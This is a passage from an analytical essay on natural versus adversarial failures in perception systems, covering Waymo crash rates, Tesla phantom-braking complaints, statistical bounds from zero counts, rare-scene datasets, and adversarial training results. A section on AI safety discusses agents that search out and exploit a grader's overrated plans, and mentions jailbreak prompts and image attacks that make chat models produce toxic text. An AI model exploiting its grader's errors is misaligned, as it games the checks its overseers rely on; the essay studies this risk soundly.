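The human figures exclude freeways, so the comparison is a little uneven if Waymo's total includes its freeway miles. The human rate for any reported injury also includes an estimate of crashes not reported to the police, while the other two human rates do not. The gaps are large enough that they would probably remain after correcting for both problems.

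The crash rates are much weaker evidence about perception. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, and 88 of its roughly 180 injury crashes were front-to-rear collisions, a category that includes other drivers running into a stopped robotaxi. But it leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police data leave out such vehicles too. If a robotaxi braked for an obstacle that wasn't there and two cars behind it hit each other, the comparison would not include the crash, although NHTSA's order would require a report if somebody alleged that the robotaxi had contributed.

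Over these miles, misperceptions caused at most 0.67 injury crashes with contact per million miles, because that was the rate from all causes combined.

### Large fleets and zero counts

Suppose that failures occur independently at a constant rate λ per mile. Over E miles the expected number is

λ × E.

A failure expected once per million miles will occur about ten times in ten million fleet miles, though the count will usually vary between 4 and 17 by chance. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would encounter the same failure about once in 83 years. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes a company statement that Waymo was driving more than 4 million miles a week by mid-2026. At that rate, its fleet would encounter the failure about four times a week.

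The opposite problem is what to conclude when nothing has gone wrong. The chance of seeing no failures in n miles is e^(−λn). Setting this equal to 5% and solving for λ gives

λ = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n.

If a system has no failures in n trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, because a higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Waymo reports no serious-injury crashes in three of its cities, so they are good test cases for this bound.

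| City | Miles driven (millions) | Upper bound, 3/n (per million miles) | Human drivers (per million miles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.045 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

In Los Angeles, the count of zero is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer serious crashes than human drivers do. In Atlanta it is weak evidence, because the upper bound is above the human rate. Austin is borderline. Waymo calculates two-sided intervals, whose upper limit is about 3.7/n, and that would put Austin's limit at 0.175, just over the human rate.

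The Atlanta result is weaker evidence than the statement quoted by CleanTechnica suggests. According to the statement, a typical driver would have had about 1.2 serious crashes over the miles Waymo had driven there by then, and Waymo had none. But a driver expected to have 1.2 crashes would have none 30% of the time. The low rate of serious crashes in the other cities is a better reason to expect a low rate in Atlanta.

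### When the software or the route changes

Both calculations assume a constant rate and independent miles, and the closed-lane incidents of autumn 2026 violate both assumptions. Recall filings count vehicles and known incidents rather than miles, so the mileage needed to calculate a rate has to come from another source. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo's fleet would have covered about 21 million miles between 1 October and 6 November, when it had eight such incidents. That is 0.38 incidents per million miles of all driving, or 3.8 per million freeway miles if a tenth of the miles were on freeways. A rate per closed lane encountered would be even more useful, but nobody outside Waymo knows how many closures its cars passed correctly.

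Three more cars entered closed lanes on 9 November, three days after the software update that Wilkins describes. Even three days without an incident would have been little evidence that the update worked. At the earlier rate, Waymo could expect 0.65 incidents in three days, so there was a 52% chance of seeing none even if the update did nothing. Waymo would have needed about two weeks without an incident to show at 95% confidence that the rate had fallen at all. The next update would then restart the count, unless engineers had good reason to think that it did not affect the relevant behaviour.

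The failures of the three cars on 9 November were also probably not independent, because robotaxis with the same software tend to make the same mistakes. This makes the bound of 3/n too optimistic, since a thousand trips down one road provide much less evidence about other roads than a thousand trips down different ones.

A change in routes can change the incident rate even if perception stays the same. Waymo offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas before it stopped them in November, according to Aguilar Prieto. While the cars stay off freeways, they will have no freeway incidents, even if the software is no better at recognising a closed lane. Expanding to new places can raise the rate by exposing the cars to new conditions. Waymo acknowledges that the cities in its crash data get no appreciable snow, so no number of miles in Phoenix and Los Angeles can put a bound on failures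 in snow. In July 2026, Waymo announced that it would soon begin driverless trips in Denver, where snow is common.

### Phantom braking

Drivers call it "phantom braking" when a car slows sharply with nothing in its way. In February 2022 NHTSA opened an investigation into reports of it in Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022) lists 354 complaints in nine months for an estimated 416,000 cars. By 4 May the number of complaints had reached 758, according to NHTSA's letter to Tesla (2022).

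When the agency closed the case in June 2026, it had received 1,182 complaints, and Tesla had supplied 25,731 reported incidents. Without duplicates, the total was 25,900, from a population of 695,000 cars (NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026)). The agency's complaints therefore amounted to less than 5% of the total. The closing summary gives the February 2022 figure as 314 instead of 354, without explaining the difference.

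Even the 25,900 figure counts reports, and one report can cover many events. VehicleFlaws' *NHTSA Complaint #11467841* reproduces a complaint from a Model 3 owner in Utah whose car braked unexpectedly "2 to 5 times per 30 miles" on every highway trip for about six months. If the owner drove 5,000 highway miles in that time, this single complaint covers roughly 330 to 830 events.

The mileage needed to calculate a rate is also missing. In *Information Request ID PE22-002-02* (2024), NHTSA asked Tesla for every car's latest mileage and for the mileage at each incident, but the closing summary contains no mileage. The rate should in any case count only miles driven with cruise control or Autopilot on. If each of the 695,000 cars had driven 5,000 such miles, the reported incidents would come to 7.5 per million miles. The owner in Utah had between 67,000 and 167,000 incidents per million miles.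 The true average probably lies between these figures, but the range is too wide to give a useful estimate.

The complaints do not give a reliable trend either. They rose around the time of a Tesla recall, the opening of the investigation and the news coverage, so publicity probably accounts for some of the increase. They later fell to 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. Tesla's software updates of February and March 2022, which were aimed at the problem, may well have worked, but owners may also have got used to the braking or given up reporting it.

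It is unclear how many of these events were misperceptions. Many drivers described sunny weather and shadows on the road, which suggests that the software mistook shadows for obstacles. Some of the behaviour in Tesla's data also coincided with the company's switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021. The 2024 letter mentions 148 video clips "determined to be false positive slowdowns" but doesn't give the number of clips the reviewers watched, so the share of false positives can't be calculated either. NHTSA found no collisions and closed the case because the hazard appeared low, but noted that this was not a finding that no defect exists.

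Another Tesla investigation concerned Actually Smart Summon, a feature that brings a parked car to its owner. Electrek's *NHTSA closes Tesla Smart Summon probe after 159 incidents* gives at least a rough figure for its use, "millions of sessions". If that means at least two million, the known incidents come to at most 80 per million sessions. All 159 involved minor property damage, so the count would leave out sessions in which the car misjudged an obstacle but stopped in time.

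### Disengagements in California

Companies testing self-driving cars in California have long had to report disengagements, when the software switches off or the test driver takes over. These reports are a closer measure of misperceptions than crash reports because they include mistakes that a driver caught, but they also include many disengagements with other causes. A careful driver who takes over early produces more disengagements than a careless one, and a company can reduce its count by testing on easy roads.

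California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has decided to replace its disengagement reports. In its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*, the DMV argues that companies were having to report routine deactivations with no bearing on safety. Under the rules announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies will report system failures, immobilised vehicles, hard braking and miles travelled. Some of the new requirements take effect in stages.

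Reporting hard braking alongside mileage is an improvement, since it could reveal phantom braking even when a robotaxi hits nothing. How much is lost depends on how companies interpret "system failure". If a test driver swerves round a pedestrian whom the software has labelled a vehicle, every component may have been working as designed, and the company might conclude that nothing failed. Police can also record mistakes that don't cause a crash. Since July 2026 they have been able to issue a notice when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law, and the company must respond within 72 hours, according to Inside Global Tech. These notices cover only violations that an officer sees.

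### What becomes public and what doesn't

The Uber crash became known because somebody died, the moon error because somebody posted a video, and the crisp-packet error because somebody called the police. Such cases leave out the millions of uneventful miles, so judging driving software by them makes failures look more common and more serious than they are. ImageNet-A is similarly selective, since it contains only images that ResNet-50 got wrong.

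Selection also makes the known incidents understate the number of misperceptions, because those that are corrected may leave no public trace. Lidar may detect a pedestrian whom the cameras missed, the software may correct a wrong label a tenth of a second later, or a Tesla driver may press the accelerator when the car brakes for a shadow.

Crash counts can't show how large the hidden part is. If q is the share of misperceptions that end in a crash, then

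misperceptions per mile = crashes caused by misperception per mile / q.

Suppose that misperceptions cause one crash per ten million miles. They would occur once per million miles if one in ten led to a crash, but once every 100 miles if only one in 100,000 did. The crash record would be the same in both cases, and no company has published the fraction of misperceptions that end in a crash. A high rate of misperception wouldn't necessarily make the car dangerous if the errors are reliably corrected.

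### How rare are the rare scenes?

Some researchers search driving recordings for unusual scenes and report what percentage of the material they kept. This percentage measures how selective the search was, not how often a perception system failed.

*CODA* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) collects 1,500 road scenes with objects that could endanger a car and are hard for detectors to recognise. Of these, 1,057 came from ONCE, a Chinese dataset of about a million scenes, which gives a frequency of about 0.1%. The researchers used lidar to find objects near the car and removed buildings, vegetation and other background. They then ran a detector trained on similar roads and removed the objects it recognised. This left about 10% of the scenes, from which people picked the final ones by hand. The other 443 scenes were chosen from two smaller datasets without this automatic search, so they can't be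 used to estimate a frequency.

The third step is a form of adversarial filtering, with the detector as the filter model. The 0.1% therefore depends partly on that detector, and a better one would have left fewer scenes. "Rare" here mostly means absent from the standard list of classes for driving detectors. More than 90% of the marked objects belong to classes outside that list, and most are things like traffic cones and barriers, which drivers see all the time. The best detector had an average recall of 12.8%, meaning it found roughly an eighth of the objects. The score was low largely because the standard detectors had no class for most of them.

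Waymo's dataset contains 4,021 recordings of what Xu and colleagues call long-tail scenarios, which they say occur with a frequency of less than 0.03%. The figure comes from a trial on 6,391,012 miles of driving. An automatic search picked out 6,888 miles, and human reviewers kept 30% of what it found. That leaves

6,888 × 0.30 / 6,391,012 ≈ 0.032%,

or about one mile in 3,100. So the frequency is slightly more than 0.03%, not less, and it is a share of miles, whereas CODA's is a share of pictures.

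Xu and colleagues searched for situations such as construction zones, groups of cyclists, animals on the road and vehicles cutting in. Because they weren't searching for mistakes, a good driving system might handle nearly all of these scenes. The search may also have missed some of the worst misperceptions, because many of its rules relied on labels that software had produced. If the software failed to detect a pedestrian, a rule about pedestrians would not pick out the scene. The researchers reduced this risk by also searching with Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, and by adding some scenes by hand.

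To get from the frequency of rare scenes to a failure rate, one needs the failure rate in both kinds of driving:

P(failure) = P(failure | rare) · P(rare) + P(failure | ordinary) · P(ordinary).

If 0.032% of miles are rare ones, a million miles include about 320 of them. Software that fails on 1% of these would fail about three times. If it also fails on one in 100,000 ordinary miles, that adds about ten failures. Most failures would then happen in ordinary scenes, even though a failure is a thousand times as likely on a rare mile. The dataset can't provide either failure rate, because its score measures how closely a program's planned path matches paths that people rated, not whether the program recognised what was there.

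### What data would settle it?

Public data are enough to calculate Waymo's crash rates per mile and an upper bound on how many of its injury crashes misperceptions could have caused. For Tesla's phantom braking, they give only a minimum number of events. They aren't enough to calculate a rate of misperception for either company.

A company could measure its failure rate by drawing a random sample of its miles, having people label what was there, and comparing the labels with what the software detected at the time. With k failures in the sample, the margin of error is about 2/√k of the estimate, so 100 failures give a margin of 20%. If the software seriously misperceives something once per thousand miles, the company would need to review about 100,000 miles to find 100 failures, or about 3,300 hours of driving at 30 mph. That is expensive but possible. If the rate is once per million miles,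 the company would need to review 100 million miles, which is too many to check by hand.

For the rarer failures, the company would have to use software to flag suspicious moments, such as hard braking, disagreement between camera and lidar, or a label that changed. People would check those moments, along with a random sample of the rest to estimate how many failures the software had missed. The company would need to publish the software version and the miles driven on each type of road with the results, so that readers could distinguish an improvement from a change of route.

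Regulators could get a partial answer with less effort. In *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, NHTSA has sought approval to continue collecting crash reports for three more years. Requiring each company to report mileage as well would make it possible to calculate crash rates. California's new rules will require this for self-driving cars in the state, but they don't cover privately owned cars with Level 2 driver assistance, which were the subject of the phantom-braking complaints.

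## Do natural failures matter if nobody is searching for them?

Natural failures matter even without an attacker if a system is used often enough or a single mistake does enough harm. But training models to resist attackers has mostly done little to reduce these failures and has sometimes increased them.

The argument that they don't matter has three steps:

1. A model's weak spots fill a tiny share of its possible inputs.
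2. Ordinary use supplies inputs without seeking out the weak spots.
3. Ordinary use therefore rarely hits them, and they do little harm unless someone optimises for them.

Optimising here means searching through many inputs for one that produces a particular result, as an attacker does.

### Defenders and critics

Writers on AI safety mostly discuss this argument in connection with future systems far more capable than an image classifier. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reply to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superhuman AI to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the strange behaviour of chatbots given jailbreaking prompts, which users write to get round a model's rules, as a sign of how a smarter AI might behave in a new environment. Barnett and colleagues answer that this behaviour shows little, because there is no reason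 to expect such an AI to work in an environment that selects its inputs adversarially. They add that millions of people use AI every day in situations missing from its training data, and rarely catch it plotting against them.

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith notes that crafted adversarial examples fool image classifiers but not people, yet the classifiers may still be reliable enough for real use, even on unfamiliar pictures. He thinks a system's behavior on the inputs it actually receives is what matters. He applies the same reasoning to AI systems with motives unlike ours, though he also thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on such systems once they are smarter than people. Quintin Pope similarly argues in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* that training doesn't involve intelligent opponents to the same extent as computer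 security does.

Failures that seldom occur in ordinary use still matter if even one is unacceptable, so some researchers want protection against the worst case. In AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), Ziegler describes a project in which a program writes stories and must never introduce an injury. The injury stands in for a catastrophic act by a future AI. A classifier rejects drafts until one passes. The researchers trained the classifier on inputs chosen to fool it, hoping the system would never fail on any input.

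Carlsmith and Ziegler disagree less than they seem to, because they have in mind errors with different consequences. An error rate of a few in a thousand is good enough for labeling pictures in a photo album but may not be for an emergency braking system.

### How small a share?

"A tiny share of possible inputs" could mean a tiny share of all possible pixel arrangements or a tiny share of the images a system receives in use. The share in use is the relevant one. Most pixel arrangements look like static, so even the set of all real photographs is a tiny share of them. A weak spot could therefore be a negligible share of pixel arrangements and still include many of the photographs people take.

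Goodfellow similarly argues, in a dissenting passage of the paper he wrote with Gilmer and colleagues, that the volume of a model's errors is usually irrelevant. His example is the attack that made a model classify a panda as a gibbon. It produces a single altered image for each photograph, so these images have no volume, yet most undefended models are very likely to misclassify them.

The prevalence of natural failures can at least be estimated roughly for ordinary photographs, on which strong classifiers from 2022 made about 5 to 9 obvious errors per thousand. An app that labelled ten million photographs a day at that rate would make 50,000 to 90,000 obvious errors a day. If a better model cut the rate to one in a million, the app would still make ten a day, so errors that are rare for each photograph can still happen daily across the whole service.

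Scale also strengthens part of Barnett and colleagues' case. With millions of uses a day, a lack of reported disasters is good evidence that conspicuous failures are rare per use. It is much weaker evidence that unnoticed failures are rare.

### Does ordinary use avoid the weak spots?

Inputs that make a model fail can occur naturally, without anyone searching for them. Gilmer and colleagues note that self-driving cars have to handle stop signs blown over by the wind, junctions where the sign is missing, and pedestrians in shirts with road signs printed on them. They also cite an experiment in which moving an object around in the background sometimes made a detector miss other objects. A car that takes the same route every morning will encounter the same fallen sign each time, so the images it has to process are not like test images drawn at random.

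Routine software can have a similar effect. Ford and colleagues tested a network trained on noisy pictures. It was 57% accurate on ImageNet photographs with the heaviest level of added noise, but 10% accurate on the published version of the same test, which stores the pictures as compressed JPEG files. The network's label for one picture changed from "space shuttle" at 99% confidence to "submarine" at 52%, although people can hardly see the difference between the two versions. Nobody chose the compression to fool the network, but these pictures were already full of artificial noise, so they aren't natural adversarial examples.

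Searching for failures makes them far easier to find. Models score 2% on ImageNet-A because its images were selected for causing mistakes. Models also fail on photographs that nobody selected this way, but much less often.

### Copies that share a mistake

An average error rate also doesn't show how failures cluster. Suppose that a thousand cars pass each odd scene on a road, and that each driver has a one-in-a-thousand chance of misjudging it. If the drivers err independently, each scene causes about one failure. If the cars all run the same software, and each scene fools either all of them or none, then about one scene in a thousand causes a thousand failures and the rest cause none. The average is the same, but the failures are concentrated at one scene. Real fleets fall between these cases, because the cars see a scene from different angles and in different light. The two Waymo cars that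 hit the same towed pickup a few minutes apart are a small example of this clustering.

Goodfellow says that security depends on whether errors are easy to find, shared between models and repeatable. The last two also matter without an attacker. ImageNet-A's images fooled networks that were not used to select them, so a company that switches to another supplier's model may keep some of the same weaknesses.

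Identical copies do have an advantage, since one update can correct them all. Barnett and colleagues expect AI to become safer as developers deploy a system, observe its problems and patch them. This works if a patch also covers cases slightly different from the ones that prompted it. That isn't guaranteed. The ResNet-50 trained on four fifths of ImageNet-A did no better on the remaining fifth.

### When the system does the searching

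The argument also assumes that nothing inside the system is searching for failures. *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* (Turner and Baker, 2022) describes a design with an actor that proposes plans and a grader that scores them. Any realistic grader will score some bad plans too highly. If the actor's only aim is a high score, it will look for those plans even without an outside attacker.

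Turner and Baker treat this as a case of the optimiser's curse: choosing the highest-scoring of many options favours options whose scores are too high by mistake. The danger grows with the number of options. If a grader badly overrates one plan in a thousand, the chance that n independent plans include at least one of these is

1 − 0.999ⁿ.

That is 0.3% for three plans and 63% for a thousand. Turner and Baker accept that the curse does little harm to a person choosing among three research projects. They doubt that anyone can build a grader that withstands a powerful search, and they advise against building the search.

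Whether a capable AI would search for its own weak spots is disputed. In the online discussion *Do the safety properties of powerful AI systems need to be adversarially robust?*, one contributor describes an agent that simulates many possible futures and picks the one its value network, the part that rates outcomes, scores highest. In this view, the agent would tend to find the network's mistakes. Another contributor objects that an agent has no reason to steer towards flaws just because they exist. For example, an agent that has learned to value diamonds has practice in producing diamonds, and little reason to think about fakes that its value network would accept. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR AI, argues that the answer depends on the system's design. A system is more likely to exploit a weaker helper model if its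 training rewards it for scoring well with the helper, and less likely if its goal is largely independent of the helper's output.

Tests on image classifiers can't settle that dispute, because classifiers don't make plans. But a milder form of the curse affects ordinary perception software. Suppose a school has 100 cameras, and its gun detector checks one frame per second from each for eight hours a day, with a false alarm on one frame in a million. It will check 2.88 million frames and raise about three false alarms a day. If guns almost never appear, nearly every alarm will be a mistake. The detector flags the frames it scores highest out of millions, which amounts to a search for the frames it overrates.

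### Errors that attackers find

Gilmer and colleagues, who approach the question from a security perspective, conclude that errors found by an attacker's search are "still just errors" and worth removing if possible. They dispute what most defences assume about attackers.

More than fifty papers on defences assumed, roughly, that the attacker receives a random picture and may change it only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system where an attacker would have to make an invisible change, and found none. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over or put a bag on it. People who illegally stream boxing matches crop the video or film a television screen, and their viewers don't mind. An intruder who has to get past both a face scanner and a human guard would rather have a good disguise than a pair of glasses that fools only the scanner.

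Gilmer and colleagues also tested the leading defence for handwritten digits, which was designed to withstand changes of up to 0.3 in each pixel. When they changed only background pixels, by as much as they liked, the digits stayed readable but accuracy fell to 0%. In a simpler attack, they drew a line across the digit at a random angle, and needed a median of six tries to cause an error. A defence that works against changes within a set limit can therefore still fail against an attacker who ignores that limit.

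Many of the defences they reviewed also increase errors on the standard test pictures. Such a defence makes a model more vulnerable to the test set attack, which uses unaltered pictures, and causes the same extra errors when there is no attacker. Goodfellow agrees that designers should consider real conditions, but he thinks assuming that attackers are never present is usually as unrealistic as assuming that they always are.

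Attackers have a clearer motive to alter pictures now than in 2018. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) studies attackers who combine an altered picture with a harmful request to make a chat model produce toxic text. But a person who uploads their own picture has little reason to hide the alteration, so the complaint about invisible changes still applies.

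### How close is the nearest error?

Ford and colleagues give the most precise link between errors that occur by chance and errors an attacker finds. They treat a picture as a point in a space with one dimension for each pixel value. They then add Gaussian noise, which shifts every value by a random amount drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The share of noisy copies that the model gets wrong is μ.

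Now assume that the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat and lies at distance d from the picture. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the picture across, and that part also follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, then the share of copies that cross is 1 − Φ(d/σ). Setting this equal to μ and solving for d gives

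d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ).

A colour picture of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If σ is 0.1 and the model gets 1% of noisy copies wrong, the nearest error lies at a distance of 0.23, because Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33. A typical noisy copy lies further away, at 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.54. Random noise therefore moves the picture about 24 times as far as an attacker needs to, but the model still classifies 99% of the noisy copies correctly.

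If the model improved until it got only one noisy copy in a million wrong, its error rate would have fallen ten-thousandfold, but the nearest error would be only twice as far away, at 0.48. This supports the defenders' belief that searching makes an enormous difference. It also means that a very low rate of chance errors doesn't protect against someone who searches.

Real boundaries aren't flat, but the formula came close for most of the pictures Ford and colleagues tested. The network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of one panda photograph as a miniature poodle. From that rate, the formula predicted an error at a distance of 0.246 from the photograph, and an attack aimed at the poodle label found one at 0.189. An attack that could aim for any wrong label found one at 0.024. Ford and colleagues also use a theorem that holds for a boundary of any shape. If the model gets a share μ of noisy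 copies wrong, with μ below one half, at least half of all noisy copies lie within −σ Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error.

None of this shows how common errors are on unmodified photographs, because the formula describes noisy copies of one picture, all with the same correct label. A photograph of a dragonfly next to a shovel isn't a noisy copy of an easier dragonfly photograph, so a model could classify every noisy copy of the easier photograph correctly and still misclassify the shovel photograph as a banana.

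### Do defences against attacks reduce natural failures?

The standard defence is adversarial training, in which a model learns to correctly label training images that a program has altered to fool it. Hendrycks and colleagues compared adversarial training with other ways of training ResNet-50.

| Change to the training of ResNet-50 | Accuracy on ImageNet-A (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 2.17 |
| Adversarial training | 1.68 |
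| First training on Places365, a large set of scenes | 1.56 |
| Adding pictures repainted in the style of artworks | 2.30 |
| AugMix (blends several altered versions of a picture) | 3.8 |
| Cutout (hides random patches) | 4.4 |
| Mixup (blends two pictures and their labels) | 6.6 |
| CutMix (pastes part of one picture into another) | 7.3 |
| First training on ImageNet-21K | 11.41 |

The drop from 2.17% to 1.68% amounts to about 37 images out of 7,500, so it is weak evidence that adversarial training does harm. ImageNet-A is also a poor test of adversarial training, which usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images, because almost every network less accurate than ResNet-50 scores near the bottom of the scale on ImageNet-A, whatever its other qualities. The result does rule out a large benefit for this network.

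In a broader study, Taori and colleagues measured how well robustness to attacks predicts effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a repeat of the ImageNet test with new photographs. The correlation was −0.05, which means almost no linear relationship. For robustness to synthetic corruption, such as blur and noise, it was 0.24, which accounts for about 6% of the variation. The correlations are low partly because there was little effective robustness to predict; among the more accurate models, the most was 2.1 percentage points. Still, if defences against attacks helped greatly on new photographs, some of the defended models should have stood out.

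Adversarial training did help with consistency across video frames. On the two sets of videos, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 and 4.9 points. That means they did better on the worst frame of each group than their accuracy on the chosen frame would predict. It doesn't mean they did well. Taori and colleagues also calculate relative robustness, which compares a model f′ that has the defence with the same model f without it:

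τ = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f),

where acc₂ is accuracy on the harder test. For ResNet-50, τ averaged −8.5 points on one set of videos and −0.7 on the other. The defended networks lost less from one frame to the next, but got more of the worst frames wrong than undefended networks did. A driving company would usually prefer the undefended network here, unless it had another use for consistency.

Adversarial training has had successes outside the tests of photographs. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, one network with adversarial training and a modified design had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and was 5.7 points more accurate than its undefended counterpart. AdvProp, which trains on both attacked and ordinary pictures but processes the two slightly differently, reached 57.8% there, the highest accuracy of any model without extra data. In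 the tests by Li and colleagues, EfficientNet-B7 also scored 6.6 points higher on ImageNet-A with AdvProp. That gain may just reflect a better classifier, because an improvement of 0.8 points on ordinary pictures would be enough to predict it. Still, training on attacked pictures doesn't have to hurt performance on natural ones.

In tests by Ford and colleagues on very small pictures, adversarial training helped with noise and blur, but accuracy under the most severe loss of contrast was 55.3%, compared with 85.7% for ordinary training. Adversarial training also reduced accuracy in fog, which a car's camera is more likely to encounter than random changes to each pixel.

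### More data, or different data?

Larger training sets helped more than any defence in the comparison by Taori and colleagues, but they did not always help. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes gained 2.1 points of effective robustness on ImageNetV2, and networks trained on a billion Instagram images gained 1.5. A ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images from a Google collection lost 0.23 points.

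Taori and colleagues then shrank the ordinary ImageNet training set, cutting the number of pictures by a factor of up to 32 or the number of classes to as few as 125. Accuracy changed, but effective robustness didn't. So more pictures of the same kind seem to make a better classifier without making it especially good at unfamiliar pictures. The Places365 result in the table is consistent with this, since a large set of scenes did not improve a network's recognition of objects in odd settings.

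Taori and colleagues called the gains from data small in 2020, which was reasonable at the time. Models trained on captioned web images have since made that judgement outdated, whereas versions of CLIP trained to resist attacks still did worse on ImageNet-A than ordinary CLIP in the 2026 audit.

Malik and colleagues report the most promising recent result for adversarial training. They built image encoders trained on attacked pictures and captions at web scale into LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures. This raised accuracy on questions under strong attack by an average of 11.7 points over earlier defences that only adjust CLIP. Adversarially training the complete model helped further, but only if it started from a robust encoder. The same training made a standard CLIP-based model worse on both attacked and clean pictures.

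Large-scale adversarial training may therefore reduce the loss of ordinary accuracy that made earlier defences unattractive, but this doesn't show that it reduces natural failures. The comparisons by Malik and colleagues use pictures altered by an attack and clean versions of the same pictures, and a model can do well on both while still misclassifying a photo of a stingray on a beach.

### Natural failures as a case for defences

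There is much better evidence that weak spots cause harm without an attacker than that developers should defend models against attackers. As in Goodfellow's comparison of two classifiers, a defence that adds ordinary errors is worth using only if attacks are common enough, and without attackers it only makes the system worse. A company worried about fallen stop signs has better reason to collect pictures of them, and of many other odd scenes, than to train its software against invisible changes. Companies do have a reason to defend face scanners that must keep out impostors, but that reason doesn't depend on natural failures.

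A direct experiment could still change this. Researchers would train two copies of the same network, only one of them with large-scale adversarial training, run both on a random sample of unfiltered photographs, and have people judge which mistakes are obvious. With error rates of 5 to 9 per thousand, they would need tens of thousands of photographs to detect a one-fifth drop in the error rate.
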